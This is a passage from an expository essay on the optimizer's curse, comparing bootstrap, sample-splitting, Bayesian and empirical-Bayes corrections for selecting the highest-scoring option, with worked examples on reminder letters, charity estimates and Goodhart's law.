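Some corrections use the bootstrap, which imitates rerunning the experiment by drawing new samples, with replacement, from the original data. In each new sample, the analyst picks a winner and records how far its average exceeds the same treatment's average in the original data. The mean of these excesses estimates the selective curse, and the analyst subtracts it from the average of the winner in the original data. The choice of winner still rests on the original comparison, so the correction doesn't change regret.

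With sample splitting, the analyst instead picks the winner using half of the data and estimates its value using the other half. The luck that helped the winner does not carry over into the second half, so the estimate is unbiased for the treatment picked. But because the choice uses only half the data, the analyst picks the wrong treatment more often.

How much this costs follows from their formula for average regret. If the true gap is Δ and each group has k people, the difference between the two averages is normal with mean Δ and standard deviation σ√(2/k). The analyst picks the worse treatment when this difference has the wrong sign and then loses Δ, so

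average regret = Δ · Φ(−Δ/(σ√(2/k))),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below x. With a gap of 0.2, σ = 1 and 50 people per group, the standard deviation is also 0.2. The analyst is wrong with probability Φ(−1), or 16%, and the average regret is 0.032. With 25 people per group, the probability of a mistake rises to 24% and the regret to 0.048, half as much again.

The table gives the same calculation for other gaps in the grid. The second column shows how much, on average, the winner's uncorrected figure exceeds its true value when the analyst uses all the data.

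| Gap between treatments | Overestimate without correction | Regret, choosing with all data | Regret, choosing with half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.080 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.070 | 0.031 | 0.036 |
| 0.2 | 0.048 | 0.032 | 0.048 |
| 0.5 | 0.004 | 0.003 | 0.019 |
| 0.8 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.002 |

Splitting adds no regret when the treatments are identical, and that is also when the uncorrected figure is most misleading. At a gap of 0.5, splitting isn't worth doing, because it removes a bias of 0.004 but adds 0.016 to the regret.

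An analyst can avoid this loss by choosing with all the data and using the split only for the forecast. The forecast is then for the treatment that half the data would have picked, which is slightly worse on average than the one adopted. With a gap of 0.2, the forecast is 0.016 too low, whereas the uncorrected figure is 0.048 too high. The same applies to cross-fitting, in which the two halves swap roles and the analyst averages the two estimates.

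One of the corrections Berman and colleagues test, a Bayesian one, pulls both treatments' averages towards their midpoint, so it can't reverse their order. But it has to estimate the prior variance from the same two averages, and it sets this variance to zero when the observed gap is no larger than noise would typically produce. Both corrected averages then equal the midpoint and no longer show which treatment did better. With a gap of 0.2 and 50 people per group, this happens in almost half of experiments. An analyst who tossed a coin in those cases would have an average regret of about 0.052, which is worse than choosing with half the data. She can avoid this by choosing on the raw averages and using the corrected ones only as forecasts.

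No correction did best on every measure in the simulations. When the treatments were equal, cross-fitting had the least bias. When they were 0.8 standard deviations apart, the uncorrected figure was best or nearly best on every measure. Whenever the treatments differed, picking the one with the higher uncorrected average gave the least regret. Berman and colleagues add that this agrees with earlier theoretical work, which found, without assuming a prior, that picking the higher average minimizes the worst-case regret in large samples.

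They also ran a simulation calibrated to data from Optimizely, a platform companies use to test versions of their web pages. Each simulated experiment split 5,700 visitors equally among two to ten versions, and about 63% of visitors took the desired action on the standard version. On average, 82% of the versions had no effect, and the effects of the others had a standard deviation of about eight percentage points.

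Corrected figures gave the best forecasts. Cross-fitting had the least bias with few versions, while Bayesian and bootstrap corrections became more competitive as the number of versions grew. The uncorrected ranking gave the lowest regret, whatever the number of versions. The ranking argument predicts this because it holds for any prior, including one where most versions have no effect. The calibration makes the priors more realistic, but the results are still simulated, and every version in an experiment has the same number of visitors.

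Many companies instead test new versions against an existing one they already know well, which Berman and colleagues call a "champion-challenger" experiment. The estimates are then unequally noisy, so the first view doesn't settle whether to switch. The correction may not settle it either, because removing bias usually makes an estimate more variable. Berman and colleagues warn that it can become too variable for the company to tell whether switching is worthwhile.

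### Searching among analyses

The same selection effect can occur within a single study, when an analyst tries many ways of analyzing the data and reports the most favourable result. Biau (2026), in *The Random Analyst*, models this with candidate analyses that all estimate the same quantity, θ, without bias. With N observations, each analysis has a standard error of σ/√N. If the analyst tries n analyses with independent errors and reports the highest estimate, it averages

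θ + (σ/√N) · m(n).

As with Smith and Winkler's three equal options, searching more candidates only shifts the reported estimate.

In Biau's worked case, θ = 0, σ = 1, and there are 100 observations and 2,981 candidate analyses. An analysis chosen in advance gives estimates that average 0 with a standard deviation of 0.100. The reported estimate, which comes from the most favourable analysis, averages 0.354 with a standard deviation of 0.033. If a second team collects new data and repeats the search, it has one chance in 2,981 of selecting the same analysis, but it will probably report a similar figure. As more teams do this, the average of their results approaches 0.354 rather than the true value of 0. Agreement between studies is therefore weak evidence of accuracy if each study searched for its most favourable analysis.

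The shift grows slowly with the number of analyses n, because m(n) is never more than √(2 ln n), and it shrinks with more data. If the number of observations doubled from 100 to 200, the analyst would have to square the number of analyses, to almost nine million, to keep the shift roughly the same size. Biau notes that automated systems make very large searches increasingly practical.

Real analyses of the same data usually have correlated errors, and the number of candidates then overstates the effect of luck. Biau replaces m(n) with the Gaussian width, the expected maximum of the candidates' errors when each is measured in standard errors. Suppose an analyst makes twelve yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to include a variable, and each of the 4,096 combinations is a candidate. In Biau's model of this case, the expected shift is 2.8 standard errors, compared with about 3.6 for 4,096 independent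 candidates.

The analyst may also select on something other than the estimate, such as how well a model fits. If r is the correlation between that criterion and the error in the estimate, the shift becomes r · (σ/√N) · m(n), which has the same form as ρ · τ · m(n). Selecting on one normal quantity raises any other in proportion to their correlation. A proxy score is correlated with both the true value and the noise, so selecting the highest score raises both. With 100 letters, the true value and the noise each contribute 1.77 to the winner's average score of 3.55. Correction removes the noise from the forecast, but the service has already chosen the letter partly because of that noise.

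New data can remove the shift without a prior. If the analyst evaluates the selected analysis on a fresh sample, luck in the original search doesn't affect the new estimate. Unlike splitting the existing data, this leaves the whole original sample for making the choice. The protection ends if the analyst keeps consulting the new sample and changing the analysis in response, because that is another search.

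Biau also describes a direct correction, which estimates the expected shift and subtracts it. This requires a record of every analysis the analyst could have selected and of how their errors are correlated, so a reader who sees only the winning analysis cannot apply the correction. Bayesian correction of the letters requires the prior and the noise variance instead of such a record. In the normal model, a score of 3.55 has a posterior mean of 1.77 whether the service tested ten letters or a hundred, because the other letters' scores contain no information about this letter.

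## Second view: correction improves the choice when options are measured unequally well

The first view applies only when every score is equally noisy, which is rare in real trials. For example, one letter may have gone to two thousand patients and another to a hundred. On the second view, correction can then change which letter ranks first, and the new choice is better on average.

Suppose true values have a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1. Letter A scores 2.0 in a small trial, with noise variance 1. Letter B scores 1.5 in a trial four times as large, with noise variance 0.25. The weight τ²/(τ² + σ²) is 0.5 for A and 0.8 for B, so the posterior means are

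A: 0.5 × 2.0 = 1.0

B: 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2.

The service should adopt B, even though A scores half a point higher. A would need to score 2.4 for the two to be equally good choices. The probability that B is truly the better letter is only 59%.

Correction favours B here because both scores are above the prior mean. If both letters had scored −1, the posterior means would be −0.5 for A and −0.8 for B, and the service should prefer A, whose low score is more likely to be due to bad luck. But the top score among many options is nearly always well above the prior mean, so correction mostly helps the well-tested options.

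With two letters, the gain is small. If one has noise variance 1 and the other 0.25, correction changes the choice about 7% of the time and raises the average value of the chosen letter from 0.443 to 0.455. Correction matters much more when there are many letters, because the highest score then usually belongs to one of the noisiest. The table uses the hundred letters of the first view, but now half have large trials and half have small ones. The figures are averages under the normal model, computed by numerical integration.

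| Noise standard deviation, large and small trials | Highest score | True value, choosing the highest score | True value, choosing the highest posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 0.71 and 1.41 | 3.95 | 1.45 | 1.86 |
| 0.5 and 2 | 5.03 | 1.03 | 2.01 |

The best of the hundred letters is worth 2.51 on average, so in the bottom row correction cuts the average regret from about 1.5 to 0.5. The highest score in that row comes from a small trial about 99 times in 100. A service that discarded all fifty small trials and took the highest remaining score would do almost exactly as well as one that corrected everything.

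### Smith and Winkler's remedy

In *The optimizer's curse*, Gelman describes Smith and Winkler's problem as a choice among many options "with different levels of uncertainty". Muehlhauser quotes their remedy in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. The chooser assigns a joint prior to the options' true values and describes the accuracy of the estimates by their distribution given the true values. After seeing the estimates, she uses Bayes' rule to find the posterior distribution of the true values, then ranks the options by their posterior means instead of by the estimates.

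A reader commenting on Muehlhauser's post quotes Smith and Winkler's reason for this. The chooser knows the estimates but not the true values, so she needs figures that are right on average given the estimates, whereas an unbiased estimate is right on average given the true value. Posterior means meet this requirement, so they remove the winner's expected disappointment. The scores D determine the chosen option w, and its true value averages E[V_w|D], which is the chooser's forecast. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* adds that Smith and Winkler do not explicitly ask whether the choices also improve, and shows that they improve unless the two rankings always pick the same option.

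The remedy can also cope with a chooser who doesn't know where the prior mean lies. In a hierarchical model, the prior mean has a prior of its own. Let the true values be normal with mean μ and variance τ², let μ be normal with mean m₀ and variance κ², and let option i have noise variance σᵢ². For someone who knew μ, the posterior mean would be μ + wᵢ(Uᵢ − μ), with wᵢ = τ²/(τ² + σᵢ²). Averaging over what the scores show about μ gives

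E[Vᵢ|D] = μ̂ + wᵢ(Uᵢ − μ̂),

where μ̂ is the posterior mean of μ. Each score is itself a noisy reading of μ with variance τ² + σᵢ², so

μ̂ = [m₀/κ² + Σ Uᵢ/(τ² + σᵢ²)] / [1/κ² + Σ 1/(τ² + σᵢ²)].

When all the scores are equally noisy, this is a weighted average of m₀ and their mean, which is how *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* describes Smith and Winkler's version.

Every option shares the same μ̂, so with equal noise the ranking still can't change. With unequal noise, the other options' scores can change which of two leading options ranks higher. Suppose letters A and B compete with ten others that each have noise variance 1, and that m₀ = 0 and κ = τ = 1. If the other ten scores average 0, then μ̂ is 0.30, and the posterior means are 1.15 for A and 1.26 for B. If they average 1, then μ̂ is 0.99, and the posterior means are 1.49 for A and 1.40 for B. A, the noisier letter,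 now ranks higher because its high score is less surprising when the other letters are good.

With a fully known prior, a given score has the same posterior mean however many options it beat. Senn (2008) discusses this as Dawid's selection paradox. Dawid's example is a farm trial that picks the highest-yielding of several crop varieties. Senn suggests that a hierarchical prior may partly resolve the paradox. Under such a prior, the other varieties' yields are evidence about how good the winner is likely to be.

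Weights can also differ because the prior variance differs between experiments. In the model that Mudd and colleagues use for online experiments, each experiment has its own shrinkage factor, which scales its prior variance up or down. A result far outside the usual range makes a wide prior more plausible, so the model shrinks that result by a smaller fraction than it would with one fixed variance.

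### Shared errors

Correlated errors can help the choice or hurt it, depending on what shares them. Take two letters whose noise has the same variance σ² and correlation r. The difference between their scores contains only the noise they do not share, so the expected difference in true value is

E[V₁ − V₂|D] = (U₁ − U₂) · τ²/(τ² + σ²(1 − r)).

Correction never changes the sign of the estimated difference, so it doesn't change the ranking. But the comparison is more reliable when the errors are positively correlated. With τ = σ = 1, the chosen letter is worth 0.40 on average if the errors are independent and 0.54 if their correlation is 0.9, close to the 0.56 that a perfect choice would give.

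Shared errors do change the ranking when only some options share them. Suppose the service tested letter A in January and letter B in February, and half of the noise variance of 1 comes from the month, such as its weather. A scored 2.0 and B scored 1.5. In both months the service also sent its standard letter, whose true value it knows from years of use, to a group as large as the others. The standard letter scored 1.2 too high in January and exactly right in February. Conditions in January therefore probably raised A's score too, and Bayes' rule gives posterior means of 0.80 for A and 0.86 for B. The noise is equally large for both letters, so the ranking reverses only because the service knows which month each was tested in.

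Correlated errors are harmful when they occur within the evidence for a single option. In the opening example, B's figure of 1.5 had a noise variance of 0.25. That figure could be the average of four analyses that each have a noise variance of 1. If their errors are independent, the average has a noise variance of 0.25 and B's posterior mean is 1.2. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because all four analysts used the same attendance records, the noise variance of the average is 0.625. B's posterior mean then falls to 0.92, which makes A, at 1.0, the better choice.

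### Ten boxes of coins

Another reader of Muehlhauser's post asked for an example in which the correction changes the decision. A commenter replied with ten boxes of gold coins. Each box is marked with two numbers: a label, which is the number of coins inside plus the difference between two dice rolls, and the number of sides on the dice. One box has the label 50 and one-sided dice, so it holds exactly 50 coins. The other nine have twenty-sided dice and the labels 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. The commenter had put 45 coins in each of the nine, so choosing the highest label, 60, yields five fewer coins than choosing the box labelled 50.

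The commenter's advice is right for these boxes, but the argument has a gap. The commenter supposes that the noise in the highest of nine labels is at about the 80th percentile or above, and guesses that this is more than 10 coins. For two twenty-sided dice, the 80th percentile is 7 coins, which would leave 53 in the box labelled 60.

The right choice depends on the prior, which the puzzle doesn't state. The noise has variance 66.5, and treating it as normal gives a fair approximation. A chooser who expects boxes to hold 50 coins or more on average should take the box labelled 60 however noisy its label is, because the posterior mean lies between the prior mean and the label. If she expects an average of 45, she should take it only if she thinks the contents vary with a standard deviation above 5.8.

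The labels are some evidence about the prior. The nine noisy ones average 48.6 and have a variance of 71.5, barely more than the dice alone would produce, so the boxes probably differ little. If the excess of 5 comes from real differences, the weight is 0.07 and the posterior mean for the box labelled 60 is 49.4, just below 50. However, the version of the James–Stein estimator that pulls labels towards their average gives a weight of 0.30 and an estimate of 52.0, which makes the noisy box the better choice. Nine labels are too few to show which estimate is better. The commenter could be confident about the reliable box only if they knew that the other nine were alike.

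### Rough estimates of large benefits

The best-known application of this reasoning is to charity. In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator, criticises donors who rank charities by a rough calculation of the good each dollar does, without accounting for how rough each calculation is. Such a ranking also doesn't reward openness, since a charity that announces a high figure and discloses nothing ranks above one that lets outsiders check a lower figure.

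His simplest example is a choice between a new restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars and an older one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the older restaurant's rating more. Karnofsky points to a formula that the website BeerAdvocate used for ranking beers,

rating = v/(v + m) × R + m/(v + m) × C,

where R is a beer's average review, v is its number of reviews, C is the average across the site (then 3.66), and m was 10. In effect, every beer starts with ten average reviews. Applied to the restaurants, the formula gives 3.97 for the new one and 4.70 for the old one. The new restaurant would need 35 perfect reviews to overtake.

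This is the posterior mean of the normal model in different notation. If single reviews have noise variance s², the average of v reviews has variance s²/v, and the weight on it is τ²/(τ² + s²/v) = v/(v + s²/τ²). So m corresponds to s²/τ², the variance between reviews of one beer divided by the variance between beers. Karnofsky notes that BeerAdvocate gave no formal reason for choosing 10, and that its rankings changed dramatically when it lowered m from a higher value. The restaurant example is less sensitive to m, since any value above about 0.7 puts the older restaurant first.

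Karnofsky also applies the formula to extravagant claims. Suppose someone estimates that an action is worth X, on a scale where actions have prior mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and suppose the estimate is so rough that its error has standard deviation X as well. The weight is 1/(1 + X²), so the posterior mean is

X/(X² + 1).

The posterior mean is 0.5 when X is 1, about 0.1 when X is 10 and about 0.01 when X is 100. Once X is above 1, a larger claim lowers the action's expected value. This is consistent with the proof that a higher score never lowers the posterior mean under normal noise, because that proof holds the noise fixed, while here the noise grows with the claim. If the error's standard deviation stayed at 10, the posterior mean would be X/101, which rises with X.

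The philosopher Toby Ord, then at the charity-advice group Giving What We Can, replied in the comments. He agreed that estimates need adjusting, and more so when the evidence is weak. But he thought the normal prior was wrong for the most extravagant claims, and that Karnofsky's criticism should not count against choosing the highest expected value. The mistake is to treat a raw estimate as an expected value. That is also the second view's position, and it fits the earlier proof that the highest posterior mean is the best choice. Karnofsky goes further, doubting that anyone can usually make the adjustment by formula, and the third view starts from that doubt.

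### A sure alternative

Sometimes the estimate for one option has hardly any noise. Karnofsky imagines someone who would certainly save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, and whose wild guess is that giving $1,000 to medical research would save two lives. The raw estimates favour the research, but correcting for the roughness of the guess can reverse the ranking.

Suppose the errors of Titotal's evaluator have the larger standard deviation of 200, so that the weight on each estimate is 0.2, and she compares thirty programmes. The highest estimate averages 457 lives per million dollars, but the programme it belongs to saves only 91 on average. Suppose she could also fund a programme that she knows saves 150. Without correction, she will almost always fund the programme with the highest estimate, and will save on average about 59 fewer lives per million dollars than the known programme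 would. With correction, she funds the known programme unless the highest estimate exceeds 150/0.2 = 750, which happens in about 1% of such comparisons.

The thirty programmes are equally noisy here, so correction doesn't change their order, as the first view predicts. It does change the decision, because it shows that none of them is likely to be good enough to fund. If the errors had a standard deviation of 50, the top programme would be worth 183 on average, and funding it would usually be right.

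### Options from different groups

Options can also differ in their priors. Ord said that Giving What We Can informally weighted estimates towards the average for "that kind of intervention". Suppose letters that state the cost of a missed appointment have an average true value of 1, other letters have an average of 0, and τ = σ = 1 within each group. A letter that doesn't state the cost and scores 2.0 has a posterior mean of 1.0. One that states the cost and scores 1.5 has a posterior mean of 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25, so the service should choose it.

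In general, when two groups have the same τ and σ, and prior means that differ by d, an option from the better group should win whenever its score is less than

d · σ²/τ²

below its rival's. With accurate scores this head start is negligible. With very noisy scores it can outweigh almost any difference that the trials turn up.

Options with noisier measurements can also belong to a group with a different prior mean. In the opening example, A beats B again if A's group has a prior mean of 0.5, because A's posterior mean is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.25. A service that runs small trials only for promising new ideas would be wrong to pull their estimates towards the average of all letters.

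The difficulty is choosing the group. Karnofsky asks whether the prior for a deworming charity should come from deworming charities, health charities, all charities or all altruistic spending, and says nobody has the averages for any of them. In the comments on GiveWell's post, David Barry shows how much the answer can matter. He supposes that a published estimate of roughly $100 per life saved describes a charity at the threshold of the top 5% in its field. A typical charity in that field then spends about $4,500 per life saved if the middle 95% span a factor of 10,000 in cost-effectiveness, but about $260 if they span only a factor of 10.

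### Where the gain comes from

In all these cases, the chooser makes better choices than the scores alone would allow because she uses other information, not because a calculation adds any. If the service finds a note reading "2.0 and 1.5" and knows that one score came from the large trial and the other from the small one, but not which, Bayes' rule gives an expected true value of 1.26 for the letter that scored 2.0 and 1.00 for the other. The service should therefore pick the letter with the higher score. It should switch to B only after learning which trial produced which score.

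The chain rule measures this contribution. Write S for the size of a letter's trial. Then

I(V;U,S) = I(V;U) + I(V;S|U).

In the bottom row of the table of a hundred letters, the score alone contains 0.43 bits of information about a letter's true value, and the score and trial size together contain 0.66. The trial size alone contains none, because good and bad letters are equally likely to get a large trial, but it shows how far to trust a known score. Without the trial sizes, no rule could raise the chosen letter's average value much above 1.03. Correction achieves 2.01 without violating the data processing inequality because it uses the trial sizes as well as the scores.

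A group label adds information more directly. Before any trial, the service knows something about a letter that states the cost of a missed appointment. The label narrows the prior, as the archive of earlier trials does, and the score then adds further information.

The first view's claim that correction doesn't change the choice therefore holds only when the options have the same noise and the same prior, and the chooser doesn't already know the value of any of them.

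Even when trial sizes differ, the highest score among letters with the same trial size and the same prior still has the highest posterior mean. If fifty letters had large trials and fifty had small ones, the service can correct only the top score from each group and adopt the letter with the higher corrected score, because correcting the other ninety-eight cannot change the choice.

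## Third view: the ideal correction is out of reach

So far the service has known the prior mean, how much letters differ and how noisy each trial is, which is all it needs for a correction. On the third view, real choosers rarely know these figures well enough. The option with the highest posterior mean is still the best choice, but without accurate figures they can't compute the posterior mean that the proof refers to, and the one they can compute may mislead them.

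Abram Demski, who works on AI alignment (how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend), came to this view after defending the opposite one. In *Robust Delegation*, a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he claimed that Bayesian reasoning defeats the regressional kind of Goodhart's law, which comes from noise alone. He withdrew that claim in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019).

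His argument depends on what counts as predictable disappointment. Posterior means are right on average under the chooser's own prior, so she cannot predict that the winner will disappoint her. But if the prior is wrong, anyone who compares her past forecasts with the results may find that the forecasts were consistently too high. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* makes the same point about Smith and Winkler's remedy. It adds that people usually assume too wide a prior, because they are expressing their own ignorance, so part of the overestimate remains after the correction.

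Demski therefore asks for calibration, meaning that nobody could systematically improve the forecasts by adjusting them according to their size. If the service forecasts a gain of two points for many letters, those letters should gain two points on average. This is a modest requirement, because a service could meet it perfectly by giving every letter the same forecast, the true average gain across all letters, which wouldn't help anyone choose which letter to adopt. Demski compares calibration to a unit test, a basic check that any sound software should pass.

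Bayesian learning will usually correct a bad prior in time if the prior gives some probability to the truth. Demski calls this assumption realizability, and without it more data may not help. Suppose a coin is fair, but a Bayesian considers only two possibilities, that it lands heads 40% of the time or 60% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds on 60% by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. After 1,000 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 25, so she gives odds of about 25,000 to one on one of the two wrong answers. If she keeps tossing, she will eventually become just as sure of the other.

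Demski accepts that a chooser who has quantified her uncertainty as well as she could can do no better than maximize expected value, provided that the true values come from her prior or that the prior records exactly what she believes. He thinks neither condition is realistic, because the world is far more complicated than any distribution a person or a program can write down. In practice people hope for a prior that is good enough, and how good it must be depends on the decision.

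### When a wrong prior changes the choice

Take the hundred letters with τ = σ = 1, and suppose the service believes that true values have a standard deviation of 2. It will multiply scores by 0.8 instead of 0.5, and forecast 2.84 for a winner worth 1.77. But it will still adopt the same letter as it would have with the right prior, because it multiplies every score by the same number.

When the noise is unequal, a mistake can also lead to the wrong choice. In the second view's opening example, letter A scored 2.0 with a noise variance of 1, and letter B scored 1.5 with a noise variance of 0.25, so their posterior means were 1.0 and 1.2. Suppose B's large trial took place in a single unusual clinic, and its noise variance was really 1. B's posterior mean is then 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75. The service adopts B expecting 1.2 but gets 0.75 on average. If it had followed the raw scores, it would have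 chosen A and could have expected 1.0.

The table shows results for a hundred letters when the service assumes the wrong standard deviation for the true values, which is actually 1. In the equal case, the noise standard deviation is 1 in every trial. In the unequal case, it is 0.5 in half the trials and 2 in the other half, and the service knows which are which. The figures are averages under the normal model.

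| Assumed standard deviation of true values | Equal noise: forecast | Equal noise: true value | Unequal noise: forecast | Unequal noise: true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 1.77 | 1.26 | 2.01 |
| 1 (correct) | 1.77 | 1.77 | 2.01 | 2.01 |
| 2 | 2.84 | 1.77 | 2.73 | 1.60 |
| No correction | 3.55 | 1.77 | 5.03 | 1.03 |

When some trials are noisier than others, assuming twice the real spread lowers the winner's value from 2.01 to 1.60, because the service trusts high scores from small trials too much and adopts one of them more than half the time. That is still much better than not correcting at all. Assuming half the real spread makes the forecast far too low but hardly affects the choice, because it only pushes the service further towards the large trials, which nearly always include the best choice.

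Correcting for the wrong amount of noise can be worse than not correcting at all. Suppose the service believes that fifty of its trials had a noise standard deviation of 0.5, when all hundred had 2. It will almost never choose from the other fifty. The letter it adopts is worth 1.01 on average, although the service forecasts 4.02. The letter with the highest score is worth 1.12 on average.

So correction depends most on the prior in the cases where correction can improve the choice. When the options' proxies are equally noisy, the prior's spread doesn't affect the ranking, whether it is right or wrong.

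There is a limit to the damage, though. Let mᵢ be an option's ideal posterior mean, m̂ᵢ the one the chooser computes, and eᵢ = m̂ᵢ − mᵢ her error. Suppose she picks option w, while option b has the highest ideal posterior mean. She picked w because m̂_w ≥ m̂_b, and substituting m + e for each m̂ gives

m_b − m_w ≤ e_w − e_b.

Her expected loss is at most the difference between the two errors, so an error that raises both figures equally causes no loss. In the two-letter example, the error is 0.45 for B and zero for A, and the loss is 0.25.

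A rough prior is often enough. If only one figure changes at a time, B is the better choice as long as its noise variance is below 0.5, the prior mean is below 0.67 and the prior variance is below 2. The people running a service don't need exact values if they are confident that the figures are within these limits.

A reader of Demski's essay asked why an overestimate matters if the option with the highest score is still the best one. Demski replied that it can matter unless the chooser's last step is to apply a single increasing function as the correction. He imagines options with values up to 1, where forecasts above 0.99 are nearly always far too high, with true values averaging 0.5. Someone who had noticed this would choose an option with a forecast of about 0.989 instead. Earlier decisions, such as whether to pay to keep a whole category of unreliable options available, may also depend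 on the size of the forecast.

### Priors where there are no records

Chris Smith spent about two and a half years at GiveWell, mostly in charge of its main cost-effectiveness analyses. In *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), an essay on the website Coverage Critic, Chris Smith accepts that Smith and Winkler's remedy may be excellent for an organisation that has estimates for many past projects and precise measurements of their results. Funders of charity seldom have such records, and they cannot have them for new causes. The essay borrows the term "wrong-way reduction" from the writer David Chapman to describe replacing a hard problem with a simple method that needs something we usually don't have, which in this case is the prior.

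One of the essay's examples is GiveWell's case for charities that treat parasitic worms, which rests on follow-ups to a single study. The follow-ups found large gains in income many years later, but the children in the study had much heavier infections than are typical today, and none of the health measures easily explains the gains. To forecast the effect of a current programme, GiveWell has to estimate several things that nobody has measured. Chris Smith thinks the problem is worse for unprecedented events. When asked for the chance that someone will emulate a whole human brain on a computer within a lifetime, Smith first thinks of 1 in 10,000, then of 1 in 100, and settles on 1 in 1,000.

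When people don't know how likely each possibility is, they sometimes treat them all as equally likely. This works well if a friend is waiting one block away and you don't know in which direction. But Chris Smith argues that it works badly for a vitamin programme that gives three times the dose researchers have tested. In that case, asking someone who knows about vitamins is better than assigning even odds to whether the benefit grows faster or slower than the dose.

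Karnofsky relied on an intuitive prior because a formula would leave out too much of what he knows. Chris Smith objects that anyone who can draw a prior can also do the calculation, whether or not they can justify the prior. If Karnofsky cannot do the calculation, he is using ordinary careful judgement, and calling that a Bayesian adjustment makes it sound more rigorous than it is. The essay recommends preferring options that look good under several different models, funding projects whose results come in quickly, and learning more about the subject.

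In the comments on the essay, one critic replied that all this advice makes sense to a Bayesian too. Any method that picks a top option has its own optimizer's curse, including counting how many models favour each option. The critic added that the curse affects the ordering only when some projects are better understood than others. Chris Smith answered that even poorly understood projects differ in how well we understand them, and that we don't know how well we understand each one. If so, the curse affects the ordering in most of these decisions, and they resemble the example of letters A and B, where the service misjudged how noisy one trial was.

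Another commenter tried to show that a reasonable-looking prior can make someone choose worse than chance. Suppose she has ten coins and wants the one that lands heads most often. She knows that one of them lands heads 70% of the time. The other nine are fair, but she doesn't know this, and she treats every frequency of heads between 0 and 1 as equally likely. She tosses each coin twice. If one of the nine lands heads both times, Bayes' rule gives a posterior mean of 0.75 for its frequency of heads. That is above 0.7, so she takes the 70% coin only if none of the nine fair coins lands heads twice. This happens with probability (3/4)⁹, or 7.5%, whereas a random pick would find the best coin 10% of the time.

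The critic objected that if the coins are fair, the right prior puts them at 0.5 and the problem disappears, so the example only shows that a person who knows more can do better. The other commenter answered that people normally lack this knowledge. No other rule looks better by the chooser's own beliefs, yet she picks the wrong coin 92.5% of the time when she acts on them.

### A second optimizer's curse

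The *AISC team report* (2023), by a research team at AI Safety Camp, agrees that choosing by the ideal posterior mean would avoid the curse as far as the chooser's knowledge allows, but argues that nobody can do this in practice, for two reasons. First, priors are hard to specify, and the most attractive options tend to lie far from the ones people have data about, so the chooser relies most on her prior where she has the least data to check it. Second, exact updating takes too much computation. If each of fifty features of a letter may or may not matter, there are about a quadrillion combinations, and in general an exact calculation has to include them all.

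A chooser who maximizes an estimated posterior mean is still maximizing a proxy, now for the ideal posterior mean, so her choice favours options whose estimates are too high. The team hopes that this second gap is smaller than the first. The table of a hundred letters supports this. When the noise is unequal and the service assumes twice the real spread, its forecast is 1.13 too high, compared with 4.00 without correction. The forecast can also be too low, as it is when the service assumes half the real spread.

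She could add a prior over how wrong her prior might be, but that would need its own prior. The team suspects that further levels don't help, because the first estimate should already contain everything she knows. This seems too pessimistic when there are many options, because with a hierarchical prior, which is one such level, she can use the other options' scores to correct a mistaken prior mean.

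### Learning the prior from past options

An organisation with a long history doesn't have to guess its prior. In empirical Bayes, the analyst estimates the prior from data on many options. Scores have variance τ² + σ², and the service can usually work out σ² from the size of its trials, so it can estimate

τ² ≈ (variance of past scores) − σ².

This requires past scores but not past true values, which is less than Chris Smith asks for. If the service distrusts its figure for the noise, it can run every trial twice, because the covariance between first and second scores is τ² when the noise in the two trials is independent.

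With τ = σ = 1, the correct weight is 0.5, and its estimate has a standard error of about 0.07 with a hundred past letters and about 0.24 with ten. Noisier scores require far more past data. If the noise has ten times the standard deviation of the true values, estimating τ² with a standard error of half its size takes about 80,000 past options, far more than any funder of unusual projects has.

Empirical Bayes would also correct the prior of the woman with the coins, if she had enough of them. Two tosses of a fair coin give one head and one tail half the time, but her prior implies a third. If she tossed a thousand unfamiliar coins twice each, she would see about 500 mixed pairs where she expected 333, and would conclude that the coins hardly differ. With nine coins, she would see four or five where she expected three, which is very weak evidence against her prior.

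The method also assumes that new options resemble old ones. A history of reminder letters is a poor guide to the first text message.

Mudd and colleagues give each experiment its own local shrinkage factor to handle a prior that fits most experiments but not all. They simulated three kinds of mistake: a prior with the wrong mean, a normal prior when the true effects were heavy-tailed, and selection partly on a second outcome that the analysis ignored. A model with one fixed variance did best when the prior was right. The model with local factors handled the mistakes better, and it improved on the raw results in every setting.

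They then compared forecasts with the results of repeat runs for 167 real experiments. Effects were measured as the ratio of the treated group's average to the control group's. The mean absolute error, in thousandths, was 1.280 for the raw results, 1.121 with one fixed variance and 1.012 with local factors, which reduced the raw error by 21%. Because the replications are noisy too, even a perfect forecast would have shown some error. The reduction is good evidence that an imperfect prior can improve forecasts when an organisation runs many similar experiments, but Mudd and colleagues did not test whether the corrected figures led to better choices.

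They also prove that selection needs no further adjustment when each experiment tests a new change and the prior describes those changes correctly. Keeping only the results that pass a launch rule divides the joint density of effects and results, and the density of results alone, by the same constant. Bayes' rule divides the first density by the second, so the constant cancels and the posterior stays the same. The proof doesn't cover cases where a company tests the same change repeatedly and counts only the tests that pass.

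### Suspicion as evidence

Demski was answering Stuart Armstrong's optimism about Bayesian methods. Armstrong argues that people leave useful knowledge out of their priors. In *All I know is Goodhart*, he supposes that a chooser knows only that maximizing her score would make things worse than some default. His example is a factory that should make nails but is scored on how many straight pieces of metal it makes.

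Let w be the option with the highest score and d the default. If errors are equally likely in either direction, the chooser has no reason to depart from the score. But if she knows that V_w < V_d, then substituting U − X for V gives

X_w − X_d > U_w − U_d ≥ 0.

The noise in w's score must exceed the noise in d's by more than the gap between the scores. This rules out many possible patterns of noise, and more of them the higher she can push the score. She should then maximize the score minus the noise she now expects, which may lead to a different option.

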